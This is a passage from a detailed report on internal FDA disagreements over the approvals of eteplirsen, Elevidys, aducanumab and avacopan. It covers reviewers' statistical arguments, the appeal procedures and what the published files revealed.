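The protein levels reported from before treatment in the 12-boy trial are doubtful. Only three of the boys had usable tissue left from before treatment, so Sarepta added samples from six untreated boys outside the trial. The samples from before and after treatment came from different arm muscles, and some of the protein in the stored tissue may have broken down. When the level after treatment is below 1%, a small error in the earlier level greatly changes the calculated increase.

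PROMOVI was much better controlled, because each boy gave two samples from the same muscle and FDA staff watched the laboratory run the blots. But 22 of the 52 blots failed the quality checks, which left usable results for 12 boys. Eight of them gained a quarter of a percentage point of normal dystrophin or less, and only one gained more than a full point. The average gain, about 0.3% of the normal amount, was statistically significant, and Unger and Woodcock both accepted it as proof that the drug raises dystrophin.

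### Woodcock's case for approval

Woodcock wrote in her decision memo that eteplirsen did not have to turn Duchenne into the milder Becker form to benefit patients, because an extra six months or a year of walking would matter a great deal to a child. She therefore had to decide whether a small increase in dystrophin was reasonably likely to bring even a small benefit.

The reviewers doubted this partly because muscular dystrophy experts had proposed that dystrophin would need to reach about 10% of normal to help. Woodcock thought the 10% figure came from older staining studies, which gave higher readings than blots. When five laboratories tested the same three Duchenne samples, staining gave averages of about 20%, 11% and 10% of normal, while blots gave 11%, zero and 0.4%. A patient with almost no dystrophin on a blot could therefore appear to have 10% on a stained slide. She also found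 published cases of milder disease in people with less than 3%. She concluded that there was no known threshold and that differences between zero and 10% were probably very important.

The center director's best evidence came from boys with a different mutation, whose cells skip an exon without any drug and make traces of dystrophin. In a study that followed untreated patients, these boys kept walking about two years longer than the comparison group. Stained slides showed dystrophin in some of them, but a blot found none in the four boys tested. If those traces explain the extra two years, an amount too small for a blot to detect can matter. However, these boys had made dystrophin since birth, and their mutation could differ in other ways.

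Woodcock also looked for a link between dystrophin and function among the treated boys. The walking test showed little link, but boys with more dystrophin had lost fewer points on a broader set of movement tests. Her memo lists each boy's figures, so readers can check this. Across the nine boys who could still walk, the correlation between dystrophin and points lost is about −0.8. It weakens to about −0.5 without the two boys who had the most dystrophin, both of whom were missing exon 52. Woodcock thought it unlikely that boys with that mutation decline more slowly, because one of the two had started the trial in poor condition.

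In April she told the advisory committee that reviewers work hard to avoid approving a drug that does nothing but give little thought to the opposite mistake, "failing to approve a drug that actually works." She argued that patients with a fatal disease bear most of the harm from that mistake and have little say in the standards. Accelerated approval was meant to tolerate more uncertainty, she argued, so some approvals under it would turn out to be wrong. She also thought that average results could hide the boys who responded well, and that the drug looked fairly safe.

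### Unger's case against it

Unger conceded that some patients might benefit from a small increase in dystrophin, but he argued that this possibility fell short of "reasonably likely" and that Woodcock had to show why such a small amount would help. A tiny quantity of an enzyme can have a large effect because each molecule acts repeatedly, but dystrophin is a structural support. He compared the gain to clearing 1/32 of an inch from a sidewalk under ten inches of snow.

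Unger also thought that nobody could use the published studies to decide how much dystrophin was enough, because laboratories measured it so differently. Sarepta's interim chief executive had told the advisory committee the same thing. Unger added that the figures, if compared anyway, counted against the drug. In one study of Becker patients, all four with less than 10% dystrophin had weak muscles and early symptoms. Woodcock cited the same four patients, one of whom had 3% and did not depend on a wheelchair until age 25, which is late for Duchenne.

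Unger's most practical objection concerned the dose. In monkeys, exon 51 skipping in thigh muscle was 0.5% at 5 mg per kilogram, 0.6% at 40 mg and 8.2% at 320 mg. The reviewers thought that boys could safely try at least 200 mg, so the FDA might be about to approve too low a dose for a fatal disease. Unger proposed randomly assigning the boys in PROMOVI to the existing dose or a much higher one, while Sarepta supplied eteplirsen to other patients at cost. This would have answered much of Woodcock's worry about leaving patients with nothing, if the company could afford it. Woodcock doubted that it could. She told the agency's review board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and would otherwise run out of money to study this drug and similar ones.

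Unger also warned that after approval, boys would need catheters for weekly infusions and some would get serious infections. Families might refuse to leave eteplirsen to join a trial of something better. If the FDA accepted an increase of three parts in a thousand, it was hard to see what increase it could call too small. He thought the agency would probably never manage to withdraw the drug.

Much of the dispute was about what an official should do when nobody knows the minimum useful amount of dystrophin. Woodcock thought small gains could count because no threshold was known, while Unger thought the company had not met the standard because reliable data were lacking. The regulations do not define "reasonably likely", so neither could settle the dispute by citing them. Both also relied on studies they had criticized. Woodcock based her conclusion on published measurements after listing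 their faults, and Unger used the 10% figure even though he said that nobody could compare results between laboratories.

### How the appeal worked

The order of events mattered to the appeal as much as the science did. The account below comes mainly from *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016). Luciana Borio, then the FDA's acting chief scientist, chaired the board that heard Unger's appeal.

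The drug's review division, the statisticians and the clinical pharmacologists all recommended a complete response letter. The manufacturing and toxicology reviewers had no objections in their own fields. John Jenkins, who ran the Office of New Drugs and was the only official ranked between Unger and Woodcock, sided with Unger. In his appeal, Unger recorded Jenkins's agreement only as a "verbal communication", although Jenkins also sent Woodcock written criticism of her draft.

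Woodcock told the board that she had been leaning toward approval as early as 2014, before Sarepta applied. The FDA's documents list eight briefings for her before the application and seven after it, according to Pink Sheet's *Eteplirsen Review Timeline*. She also had reviewers join her at six to twelve meetings with patient groups, which often included boys with the disease and their parents. One reviewer, who spoke to the board anonymously, called these meetings "intimidating".

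More than 50 people registered to speak at the advisory committee's meeting on April 25, 2016. The committee voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the clinical results did not show that the drug worked, and 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. Three of the six votes in favor came from the consumer representative and the two patient representatives. The committee had only the doubtful data from the 12 boys, because the PROMOVI results arrived two months later.

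On May 4, before she had seen drafts of the reviews, Woodcock told the reviewers she meant to approve the drug. Unger, Jenkins and others persuaded her to wait for the PROMOVI data. On June 3 she wrote to Sarepta that the FDA expected to approve the drug within four business days if the new data showed a "meaningful" increase. The results disappointed her, and she did not approve the drug in that time. On July 14 she finalized a memo approving it, in which she said she had read Unger's memo, though he had not finished it. She told the board she already knew his views and that he was "entitled to his own opinion".

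Unger's appeal exposed a gap in the rules, because CDER's internal appeals ended with the center director, and Woodcock was a party to the dispute. CDER's ombudsman considered a special panel, much like today's Procedure C, but it could have taken another 50 business days and would have advised Woodcock herself. Unger and Woodcock agreed to skip it, since he thought she had made up her mind, and he appealed to the Commissioner's office on July 18.

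The agency's board reported on August 8. On procedure, it found that Unger had a fair chance to argue his case and that Woodcock had considered the evidence, so Borio advised against sending the dispute back. But the board called Woodcock's early involvement "troubling" and said her involvement had disrupted the usual order of review. It credited Unger's fair hearing partly to his perseverance and "perhaps dint of personality", and feared that Woodcock's conduct had discouraged others from speaking.

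The anonymous reviewer's account supports that fear. Woodcock's draft memo relied on published dystrophin research that the reviewer knew very well. The reviewer thought some of Woodcock's points were new and felt able to contribute a good deal, but sent no comments because Woodcock seemed to have already decided. She therefore finalized the scientific core of the approval without criticism from a member of her own staff who was well placed to give it, even though the formal rules left the reviewer free to object.

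The board then went beyond its remit and urged Califf to review the science himself or convene a panel of experts, because no one except Woodcock had formally reviewed Unger's scientific argument. Borio added that, in her own opinion, the data did not support accelerated approval. She also criticized Sarepta for promoting the misleading article, which the journal had never retracted.

Califf circulated a draft decision in favor of approval, and Unger and Borio objected. According to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, Unger disputed the claim that Woodcock had considered all the evidence, and Borio said the draft played down how little dystrophin the drug produced. In his final decision of September 16, Califf said he lacked the technical expertise and deferred to Woodcock's judgment and authority, Pink Sheet reported. He settled the appeal without the expert panel the board had suggested. He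 also rejected the criticism of Woodcock's conduct, finding that she had not "succumbed to pressure" from patients, the public or the press, according to BioPharma Dive.

### What outsiders learned from the file

The staff's doubts were already public. *Briefing Memorandum to the Committee* (Dunn, Bastings and colleagues, 2016), written by four officials including Unger, had set out the review team's position for the advisory committee, and the FDA released it before the meeting. At the meeting, Eric Bastings, a deputy director of the neurology division, said that the data had to support valid scientific conclusions, according to RAPS (2016), a news service for regulatory professionals.

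The published file showed what happened inside the agency after the vote. Without it, outsiders would probably not have learned that Woodcock had announced her intention to approve the drug before the reviews were ready, that she had discussed the company's finances with the board, or that the FDA's acting chief scientist thought the approval was wrong. The file also let outsiders compare the PROMOVI results boy by boy.

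Journalists used the documents within days. Endpoints News' *FDA officials* led with two senior officials' September warning to Califf that there was "no scientific basis" for expecting the drug to help. Aaron Kesselheim and Jerry Avorn, drug policy researchers at Harvard, discussed the approval's implications for FDA policy in *JAMA* later that year. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, a legal argument for restructuring the FDA, contrasts the 12 boys in eteplirsen's trial with the 290 patients in the trials of an earlier Duchenne drug that the agency had rejected.

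Pink Sheet's *Sarepta Complained To Woodcock About Exondys 51 Review Early And Often* reported on emails in which Sarepta officials complained to Woodcock about the review and begged her to approve the drug. The FDA released these emails separately from the approval package, under the Freedom of Information Act. The package showed that Woodcock was under outside pressure, but not how directly the company was writing to her.

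Some outside experts did not side with Unger. In a July 2016 letter posted by UCLA (2016), Duchenne specialists complained that neither the FDA's staff nor the committee had used the experts in the room, and questioned whether the neurology division could properly review drugs for rare diseases. Woodcock also mentioned that before deciding she had read a letter from many Duchenne experts.

### Whether the dissent changed anything

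The approval's wording was much more cautious than Sarepta's request. The company had proposed a label stating that the drug delayed the disease as measured by the six-minute walk. In the announcement reproduced in *Postmarketing safety or effectiveness data needed* (2016), the FDA based the approval on dystrophin alone and said that it had not established a clinical benefit, including better motor function. The agency also required a confirmatory trial, according to RAPS's *Sarepta wins controversial FDA approval*. Unger's appeal probably led to neither the cautious wording nor the trial requirement, because Woodcock had already rejected the walking results as a basis for approval and the trial was a standard condition.

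The approval became a precedent, although Califf had said that it would not set a new one, and Unger said "We hope not" when the question came up at a later public panel, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA's Unger On Exondys Approval As Precedent*. The FDA has since given accelerated approval to three more exon-skipping drugs based on small increases in dystrophin. *Microdystrophin Expression as a Surrogate Endpoint for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy Clinical Trials* gives the average gains as 0.92% of normal for golodirsen, 0.8% for casimersen and 5.3% for viltolarsen, against 0.28% for eteplirsen. The FDA has therefore not accepted a smaller gain for this group of drugs than it did in 2016, though two of the three gains were under one percentage point.

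The dispute resumed over golodirsen, another Sarepta drug. Staff who had opposed eteplirsen saw a chance to correct what they regarded as a mistake, according to Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta's Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*. The FDA at first declined to approve golodirsen. Unger again objected to relying on dystrophin and also raised concerns about infections and kidney damage. Sarepta appealed, and Peter Stein, who by then ran the Office of New Drugs, approved the drug. Stein also criticized the company for failing to run eteplirsen's confirmatory trial on time.

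That trial was still running when *Report of the multistakeholder drug development round table meeting* reviewed the field. The report found no functional evidence yet that the dystrophin-restoring drugs with accelerated approval slow the disease, and viltolarsen had missed the main goal of its trial. PROMOVI could not settle whether eteplirsen does. After 96 weeks, average dystrophin had reached 0.63% of normal, according to *FDA-approved antisense oligonucleotide therapies for duchenne muscular dystrophy*. The untreated boys in PROMOVI had different mutations and declined at a different rate, so the researchers instead compared the treated boys with patients from outside the trial and found that the treated boys lost walking and breathing function more slowly.

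*Recalibrating Therapeutic Priorities for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* (2026) gives an estimate closer to Woodcock's view than to Unger's. It reports that restoring 1% to 10% of normal dystrophin seems to give boys another 1.5 to 1.8 years of walking, though steroids alone give more. The estimate comes from extension studies, which have the same weakness as the original 12-boy trial, and the average dystrophin level with eteplirsen in PROMOVI was below 1%. Ten years after the approval, no randomized trial has shown whether Woodcock or Unger was right.

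The gap in the appeal rules also seems to remain. The FDA updated its agency-wide dispute guide in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm*, but left the guide's recommended practices optional for each center. Appeals under CDER's 2025 policy still end with the center director.

### Elevidys, 2023 and 2024

Sarepta's Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne, so its application went to CBER. The treatment gives muscle cells a gene for a very short, engineered version of dystrophin. Peter Marks, CBER's director, overruled the agency's scientific staff to grant accelerated approval in 2023 for children aged four and five who could walk. In 2024 he overruled them again, granting traditional approval for patients aged four and over who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not. Public Citizen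 argues that neither favorable staff reviews nor adequate trial results supported either decision. The FDA published the Elevidys memos too.

The 2024 decision went further than Woodcock's. She had ruled out traditional approval for eteplirsen because the clinical results were too weak, and she had no placebo comparison beyond 24 weeks. Marks had a year-long placebo-controlled trial of Elevidys. It had missed its main goal, a difference on a motor function scale, although treated boys did better on some other measures, such as climbing four stairs. Reviewers of eteplirsen had questioned whether there was enough dystrophin, while the harder question about Elevidys was whether an engineered protein functions like the natural one.

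In 2016 Borio, then the agency's chief scientist, told the Commissioner in writing that the eteplirsen data were inadequate. After the first Elevidys approval, Doctors for America and other groups wrote to her successor, Namandje Bumpus, to complain that leaders had ignored the staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Bumpus defended the approval, citing the agency's review of the data, the seriousness of the disease and the shortage of treatments.

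## Aducanumab, 2021: the statistical reviewer against the clinical reviewers

The FDA's review staff split over aducanumab (Aduhelm), Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. In the disputes over eteplirsen and Elevidys, by contrast, most of the review staff agreed with one another and a center director overruled them. The clinical reviewer and the clinical pharmacologists thought the FDA should grant aducanumab traditional approval, while the statisticians thought it should not approve the drug at all. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval, which was neither side's first choice.

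### Two trials with one design

The brains of people with Alzheimer's contain plaques, clumps of a protein called amyloid beta. Aducanumab is an antibody that binds to the clumps and clears them, and patients receive it by infusion every four weeks. Many researchers believe that amyloid drives the disease and that removing it might slow the loss of memory and independence. Several earlier antibodies against amyloid had failed in large trials.

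Biogen started two trials in 2015, Study 301 (ENGAGE) and Study 302 (EMERGE). The summary review by the agency's Office of Neuroscience, FDA (2021), describes them as identical in design. Each randomly assigned more than 1,600 people with early Alzheimer's to a low dose, a high dose or a placebo for 78 weeks. The main outcome was the change on the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes, an 18-point scale on which a higher score means worse memory and daily functioning. Patients started at about 2.5 points.

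The high dose changed during the trials. About two-thirds of the patients carried ApoE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's and of the drug's main side effect, swelling or small bleeds in the brain. Biogen at first limited carriers in the high-dose group to 6 mg per kilogram of body weight, while non-carriers got 10 mg. After a smaller study suggested that carriers could tolerate 10 mg if the dose rose slowly, the company amended the protocol to give them the same target as non-carriers.

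Biogen had also planned a futility analysis, a check about halfway through the trials on whether they were worth finishing. Independent data monitors estimated each trial's chance of ending in a statistically significant benefit. Under the plan, the trials were futile if that chance was below 20% for both doses in both trials. For the results still to come, the monitors assumed an effect based on pooled data from the two trials. Pooling is sensible if the trials have similar results, but if one is going well and the other badly, it underestimates the better trial's chance of success. The analysis used data up to December 26, 2018, and on March 21, 2019, Biogen announced it was stopping both trials.

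Patients had continued with their infusions and tests during those three months. Biogen then ran its planned main analysis on everything collected up to March 20:

| Change after 78 weeks | Placebo | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 301, points of decline | 1.56 | 1.38 | 1.59 |
| Study 301, difference from placebo | | 12% less decline (p = 0.23) | 2% more decline (p = 0.83) |
| Study 302, points of decline | 1.74 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
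| Study 302, difference from placebo | | 15% less decline (p = 0.09) | 22% less decline (p = 0.01) |

Because the trials were stopped early, only 58% of the patients in Study 301 and 54% of those in Study 302 had a score at week 78. In June 2019 the FDA and Biogen agreed that it would have been better not to declare futility. They formed a joint working group to find out why the two trials had different results, and Biogen completed its application in July 2020.

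### The case for relying on Study 302

Kevin Krudys, the clinical reviewer, argued that Study 302 could serve as the primary evidence for approval. The high dose beat placebo on the main outcome and on the three secondary scales of thinking and daily activities, where patients declined 18%, 27% and 40% less. He found further support in Study 103, an earlier trial designed mainly to test safety. Patients who received 10 mg per kilogram declined 67% less than the placebo group over about a year, although only 23 of them had a score at the end.

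Krudys accepted that Study 301 had failed and did not count it as evidence that the drug helped patients, but he thought there were reasons for the failure. By chance, the high-dose group in Study 301 had more than its share of patients whose disease was progressing very fast, and a few such patients can shift the average. Patients in that trial had also received somewhat less of the drug than those in Study 302, and the ones who got the most did about as well as similar patients in Study 302.

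The clinical pharmacologists, who study how a drug's dose relates to its effects, agreed with him. They simulated the trials many times and concluded that the actual pattern of results across the three studies would be "practically impossible" if aducanumab were no better than a placebo. They judged the high-dose result in Study 301 to be a false negative.

### The statistician's objections

Tristan Massie, the statistical reviewer, started from random assignment. Assigning patients at random should make the groups alike in everything except the drug, including things nobody has measured. Any difference at the end then comes from either the drug or luck, and a statistician can calculate how often luck alone would produce a difference at least that large. For the high dose, the answer is about 12 times in 1,000 in Study 302 and 830 times in 1,000 in Study 301, so the Study 301 result is what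 one would expect from a drug that did nothing.

If Biogen had run only Study 302, the p-value of 0.012 would look like good evidence. But the FDA has traditionally wanted two positive trials, because a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of significantly beating a placebo in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing it in two. Biogen ran two trials, one positive and one negative, and Massie thought no later analysis could remove the conflict between them.

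Averaging the two trials' high-dose results, weighted by precision, suggests that patients on the drug declined roughly 0.17 points less than those on placebo. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 points less to 0.04 points more, so it includes no effect. If the drug had the same true effect in both trials, their results would differ by at least this much about one time in 20. Even if the clinical pharmacologists are right that the drug had some benefit, that benefit could be much smaller than Study 302 alone suggested.

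Massie next objected to explaining Study 301 after seeing the results. How much drug patients received depended partly on when they enrolled, whether they carried ApoE ε4 and whether their brains swelled. Patients who received the most drug therefore differed from the others in ways that random assignment no longer balanced. Excluding the patients who declined fast has a similar problem. The drug was supposed to prevent fast decline, so leaving them out may hide some of its failures. The Office of Neuroscience also called these analyses exploratory and conceded that they did not remove the doubt.

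He then looked for a reason to doubt Study 302, the trial that had succeeded. Among its ApoE ε4 carriers, the placebo group did much worse after the protocol change than before it, while the high-dose group did slightly worse. If the drug's advantage came from the placebo group doing unusually badly, it might not be real. The advisory committee seemed to find this argument persuasive, according to the FDA's summary review.

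Krudys had a good answer, based on comparing the gap between drug and placebo before and after the change. The high-dose group declined 0.35 points less than placebo before it and 0.38 points less afterward, so a worsening placebo group could hardly explain the overall result. A division director in clinical pharmacology made the same point "based on the correct numbers". But the comparison fits poorly with the other part of Krudys's case, that a lower dose contributed to Study 301's failure. If it had, one might have expected the drug's advantage in Study 302 to grow when carriers' target dose rose from 6 to 10 mg, but the advantage barely changed. This is weak evidence either way, because some of the earlier patients also moved up to 10 mg and many of the later ones had no final score.

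The reviewers also disagreed about the secondary scales. Each extra test raises the chance of a false positive, so a trial plan sets the order of the tests and rules for when to stop. In Study 302, the low dose missed significance on the main outcome. Massie called the plan slightly ambiguous but read it to mean that the high dose's results on the secondary scales could then no longer count as significant. If they did count, the chance of at least one false positive could reach 9.75% instead of the usual 5%. Krudys replied that the plan had allowed a looser limit for the secondary scales and that the real figure was about 9%. Since the two figures were close, the dispute was over whether that risk was acceptable.

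The secondary results are also less independent than they look, because they come from the same patients as the main outcome. If chance had put more people with slower-progressing disease in the high-dose group, several scores would have improved together. The clinical reviewers answered that the scales measured different abilities and overlapped only modestly.

Massie's team leader (Kun Jin), division deputy director (Sue Jane Wang) and division director (James Hung) all concurred with his review. His review therefore represented his discipline's view, and Sylva Collins, who headed the Office of Biostatistics, later opposed approval in front of the center director.

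### The switch to amyloid

The FDA considered aducanumab for traditional approval for nine months. In the spring of 2021, staff took the application to the Medical Policy and Program Review Council, an internal group that advises on difficult decisions. The experts' feedback was unfavorable at the council's second meeting, on April 7. The agency seriously considered accelerated approval only after that, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce on an 18-month investigation.

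On April 26 the Office of Neuroscience and the Office of New Drugs presented the new proposal to Patrizia Cavazzoni, the director of CDER. She supported it, as did Richard Pazdur, the agency's head of cancer medicine, and Peter Marks, who would later overrule his own staff on Elevidys. Collins argued that there was insufficient evidence "to support accelerated approval or any other type of approval", according to memos reported by Advisory Board (2021). Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval* reports that Shahvree Buckman-Garner, whose office covered both statistics and clinical pharmacology, understood both arguments. On April 28 the FDA told Biogen about the change, and on June 7 it approved the drug.

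Accelerated approval shifted the argument from aducanumab's effect on memory scores to its effect on amyloid plaques. Nobody disputed that the drug clears amyloid, because scans showed large reductions in both trials. The FDA had to decide whether reducing amyloid was reasonably likely to slow decline. The Office of Neuroscience thought so because amyloid defines the disease and because, in most groups of patients, larger drops in amyloid went with slower decline. The clinical pharmacologists had found the same pattern across seven antibodies, including aducanumab.

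Massie replied that there was no compelling link between amyloid reduction and clinical decline in individual patients. In Study 302, the correlation between the two was 0.19, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The clinical pharmacologists advised against comparing individuals, since patients who clear more amyloid may differ in other ways. That is a fair warning, but it leaves only the comparison between groups, which has far fewer data points. One of those is the high-dose group in Study 301, where amyloid fell by 0.232 units relative to placebo, not far short of the 0.278 in Study 302, yet patients declined as fast as those on placebo. The Office of Neuroscience described this group as the expected exception to the pattern, but it was also one of only two large groups to receive the dose that the FDA was about to approve.

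The office acknowledged that using accelerated approval to salvage a failed study is typically inappropriate, but argued that this case was different because there was a good deal of evidence of actual benefit. That argument depends on Study 302, so the statisticians' objection to that study also applies to the accelerated approval. The agency's own 2018 guidance still stated that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that an effect on such markers would predict a benefit.

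Later trials of other drugs have given the FDA's reasoning some support. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai reported that lecanemab, another antibody that clears amyloid, had slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people. Two months later Roche's gantenerumab failed in two trials. The lecanemab result makes it more plausible that clearing amyloid can help, but it doesn't show whether aducanumab slowed decline.

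### What the public knew, and when

The statisticians' dissent was public seven months before the approval. Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab* reported that the statistical reviewers disagreed with their colleagues and wanted a new trial, citing the FDA's briefing document for the advisory committee meeting on November 6, 2020. The meeting papers also included long versions of the statistical and clinical pharmacology reviews, according to the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2021).

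Massie presented his argument at the meeting, and panelists kept returning to his review, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*. RAPS reported that some objected to voting questions that asked them to consider Study 302 separately from Study 301. The committee voted 10 to 0 against the application, with one abstention. Citeline's *Biogen’s Aducanumab Falls Hard At Panel Review* attributes the vote to the committee's view that the successful trial could not be separated from its unsuccessful twin. This was Massie's main point, and it doesn't depend on his weaker argument about the placebo group.

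The FDA did not ask the committee about accelerated approval. Billy Dunn, who ran the Office of Neuroscience, told the members that the agency was not using amyloid "as a surrogate for efficacy", and the FDA did not reconvene them when it reversed that position.

Most of what came out after the approval was about how the officials had decided:

| What became public | When |
|---|---|
| Conflicting results of the two trials | October and December 2019 |
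| The statisticians' dissent, early versions of the reviews, the committee's vote | November 2020 |
| Summary review with the officials' positions in April 2021, and memos by Peter Stein and Cavazzoni | June 22, 2021 |
| Final statistical, clinical and clinical pharmacology reviews | About a week later |
| Minutes of the policy council, and the FDA's internal review of its dealings with Biogen | December 2022, through Congress |

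FDA announced the summary review in *Aduhelm (aducanumab) Summary Review Memorandum Now Available* (2021), 15 days after the approval and well past the usual 48 hours. The final reviews followed within the 30 days that the law allows, and they also included responses to the objections. Stein, who ran the Office of New Drugs, disputed Massie's placebo argument in his memo. According to Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*, the reviewers worked hard to answer the committee's criticisms and cited results from two drugs still under investigation.

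The package did not mention that the agency's working group with Biogen had stopped inviting the statisticians around October 2019, after they raised concerns. A month earlier, about ten months before Biogen completed its application, a statistical reviewer had told colleagues at an internal meeting that the evidence was not substantial enough.

Staff of the Office of Neuroscience then spent months writing a joint briefing document with Biogen. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs on which its reviewers broadly agreed. The statisticians received a draft two or three days before their comments were due. In one exchange, the FDA asked Biogen to move a paragraph the agency had written for its own part of the document into Biogen's part. The FDA's internal reviewers later found that the document had not given the two divisions' views equal weight and that a joint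 document was "not an appropriate approach in this instance".

They completed that internal review on May 30, 2021, eight days before the approval. It became public only when the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce released it with other papers in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022). The approval package included the statisticians' detailed scientific argument but not the fact that their colleagues had left them out of the drafting.

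### Who used the file, and for what

Much of the criticism came before the review package came out. On April 2, 2021, NeurologyLive's *Reviewing Decisions and Evidence on Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease* (2021) reported on a review of the evidence by G. Caleb Alexander, Scott Emerson and Aaron Kesselheim, who had all served on the advisory committee and could work from the November papers. Kesselheim resigned from the committee on June 10, twelve days before the first memos appeared, calling the decision "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history", and two other members left in protest.

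After June, journal commentators could draw on the full reviews. Some focused on the switch of procedure, because experts had not known that the FDA regarded amyloid as an acceptable stand-in for benefit. The officials defended themselves in a journal that July. Emerson (2022), a biostatistician who turned the approval into a teaching case, treated the statistics office's negative opinion as one of several warnings, along with the futility stop and the committee's vote. A later reanalysis in a medical journal criticized both sides. It found that the statistical review had been wrong about the placebo group and about the lack of a link between amyloid and decline, and that the clinical review had gone too far in treating Study 301 as no obstacle. This was probably the best use of the published disagreement, because it tested each reviewer's claims against the data.

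Well before the approval, Public Citizen (2020) argued in a letter to the FDA that the agency's collaboration with Biogen had compromised the review. The group asked the FDA to have each application judged by staff who had not worked with the company beforehand. This letter and another in January led to the internal review. Public Citizen's evidence came from the advisory committee stage and included the joint briefing document.

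The House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce opened their investigation on June 25, three days after the first memos appeared. The published dissent helped to show that there was something to investigate. The committees cite the approval package for Collins's dissent and for the minutes of the FDA's formal meetings with Biogen, but their main findings rest on more than 500,000 pages that they obtained from the FDA and Biogen. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year. The FDA had kept no official record of 66 of the calls and email exchanges, so a publication rule could not have released one.

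The FDA defended its decision by saying it rested on a scientific evaluation described in the approval materials, Good Morning America reported, though the agency added that it had begun making changes in line with the recommendations. Cavazzoni had earlier told staff that disagreement "should be celebrated" and that every opinion was heard, according to The Hospitalist. The second claim is hard to accept without qualification because, according to the internal review, the statisticians got only a few days to comment on the document that went to the advisory committee.

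In a complaint posted by Rosen Law Firm (2024), Biogen shareholders also use Massie's review, alleging that the FDA released "effusive" briefing materials in 2020 and buried the "Massie Report". The complaint is only one side's account, but it relies on the version of his review that predates the approval.

Medicare's coverage decision mattered most to the drug's fate. The program covers most Americans over 65, and Biogen expected it to account for more than 85% of the target patients. In April 2022, Medicare limited coverage to patients in studies that the FDA, the Medicare agency or the National Institutes of Health had approved or supported. These terms show that Medicare wanted more evidence that patients benefit, but it could see that such evidence was lacking without the released dissent. The FDA had required another trial as a condition of approval, and the conflicting results had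 been public since 2019. The statisticians' reviews may have strengthened the case for limiting coverage, but the terms alone do not show by how much.

In August 2021, the inspector general of the health department, who audits the FDA, announced an inquiry into how the agency uses accelerated approval. The first report, in September 2022, dealt partly with companies' delays in running their confirmatory trials. Aducanumab raised the same issue, because the FDA had given Biogen until August 2029 to finish its trial. But the scientific dissent has little bearing on a report about late trials, which draws on the dates when trials were due and completed.

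### Off the market

Aducanumab sold badly from the start. Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year and had once projected peak sales of $18 billion a year. The Cleveland Clinic, the Mount Sinai hospitals, the veterans' health system and several insurers declined to provide or cover it. The drug brought in $3 million in 2021, and Biogen halved the price at the end of that year. In the spring of 2022 Biogen withdrew its European Union application and, after Medicare's decision, dismantled most of its sales operation for the drug.

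In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and return the rights to Neurimmune, the Swiss company that had discovered it. Existing patients could receive the drug until November. Biogen said it was shifting resources to its other Alzheimer's treatments, which by then included lecanemab, and that the decision was unrelated to concerns about safety or effectiveness. It also ended the confirmatory trial, the one study that could have shown whether Krudys or Massie was right.

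## Avacopan, 2021 to 2026: a split approval reopened

The FDA itself has reopened the disputed approval of avacopan (Tavneos), a drug for a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, whereas Biogen chose to stop selling aducanumab. Two directors approved avacopan in October 2021 against the recommendation of the clinical and statistical reviewers. In 2026 CDER proposed to withdraw the approval after learning how the developer, ChemoCentryx, had arrived at its main result. The reviewers had recommended the decision that CDER now thinks the evidence required, but most of their reasons were unrelated to what CDER later learned.

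### One trial and the result that counted

Patients with ANCA-associated vasculitis make antibodies against their own white blood cells, which then inflame small and medium-sized vessels and can destroy the kidneys or lungs. Without treatment, they survive less than a year on average. Doctors give glucocorticoids (steroids such as prednisone) along with rituximab or cyclophosphamide, which suppress the immune system, and as many as 90% of patients go into remission. But in the first year after diagnosis, the treatment's side effects kill about four times as many patients as the active disease does. Avacopan blocks the receptor for C5a, a protein fragment that attracts the white cells, and ChemoCentryx hoped patients taking it would need far less steroid.

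The company's one large trial, ADVOCATE, randomly assigned 331 patients to avacopan or to prednisone tapered over 20 weeks. Everyone also received rituximab or cyclophosphamide. Patients were in remission if they scored zero on the Birmingham Vasculitis Activity Score, which doctors use to rate active disease, and had taken no glucocorticoids for vasculitis in the previous four weeks. A committee that did not know which drug each patient was taking made the final decision. The two main outcomes were remission at week 26 and sustained remission, which meant remission at both week 26 and week 52 with no relapse in between.

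The second outcome mattered much more because the FDA had told ChemoCentryx in 2016 that it would consider approval only if avacopan beat prednisone at week 52. Suzette Peng, the clinical reviewer, later explained this requirement to the advisory committee, according to Healio's *FDA panel narrowly endorses avacopan for ANCA-associated vasculitis amid efficacy concerns* (2021). If avacopan only did no worse than prednisone, nobody could tell whether it worked or whether rituximab and cyclophosphamide had produced the results in both groups.

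In the results ChemoCentryx submitted, avacopan was noninferior to prednisone at week 26 but not superior, with a difference of 3.4 percentage points. The application depended on the week 52 result, in which sustained remission was 12.5 points more common with avacopan (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 22.3, p = 0.0132).

### The split in 2021

The FDA published its staff's doubts before the committee met on May 6, 2021. The committee voted 9 to 9 on whether the data showed efficacy, 10 to 8 in favor on safety, and 10 to 8 in favor on the balance of benefit and risk, MDedge reported. Supporters wanted an option for patients at high risk from prednisone, while opponents worried about liver damage and angioedema, a swelling under the skin, according to RheumNow.

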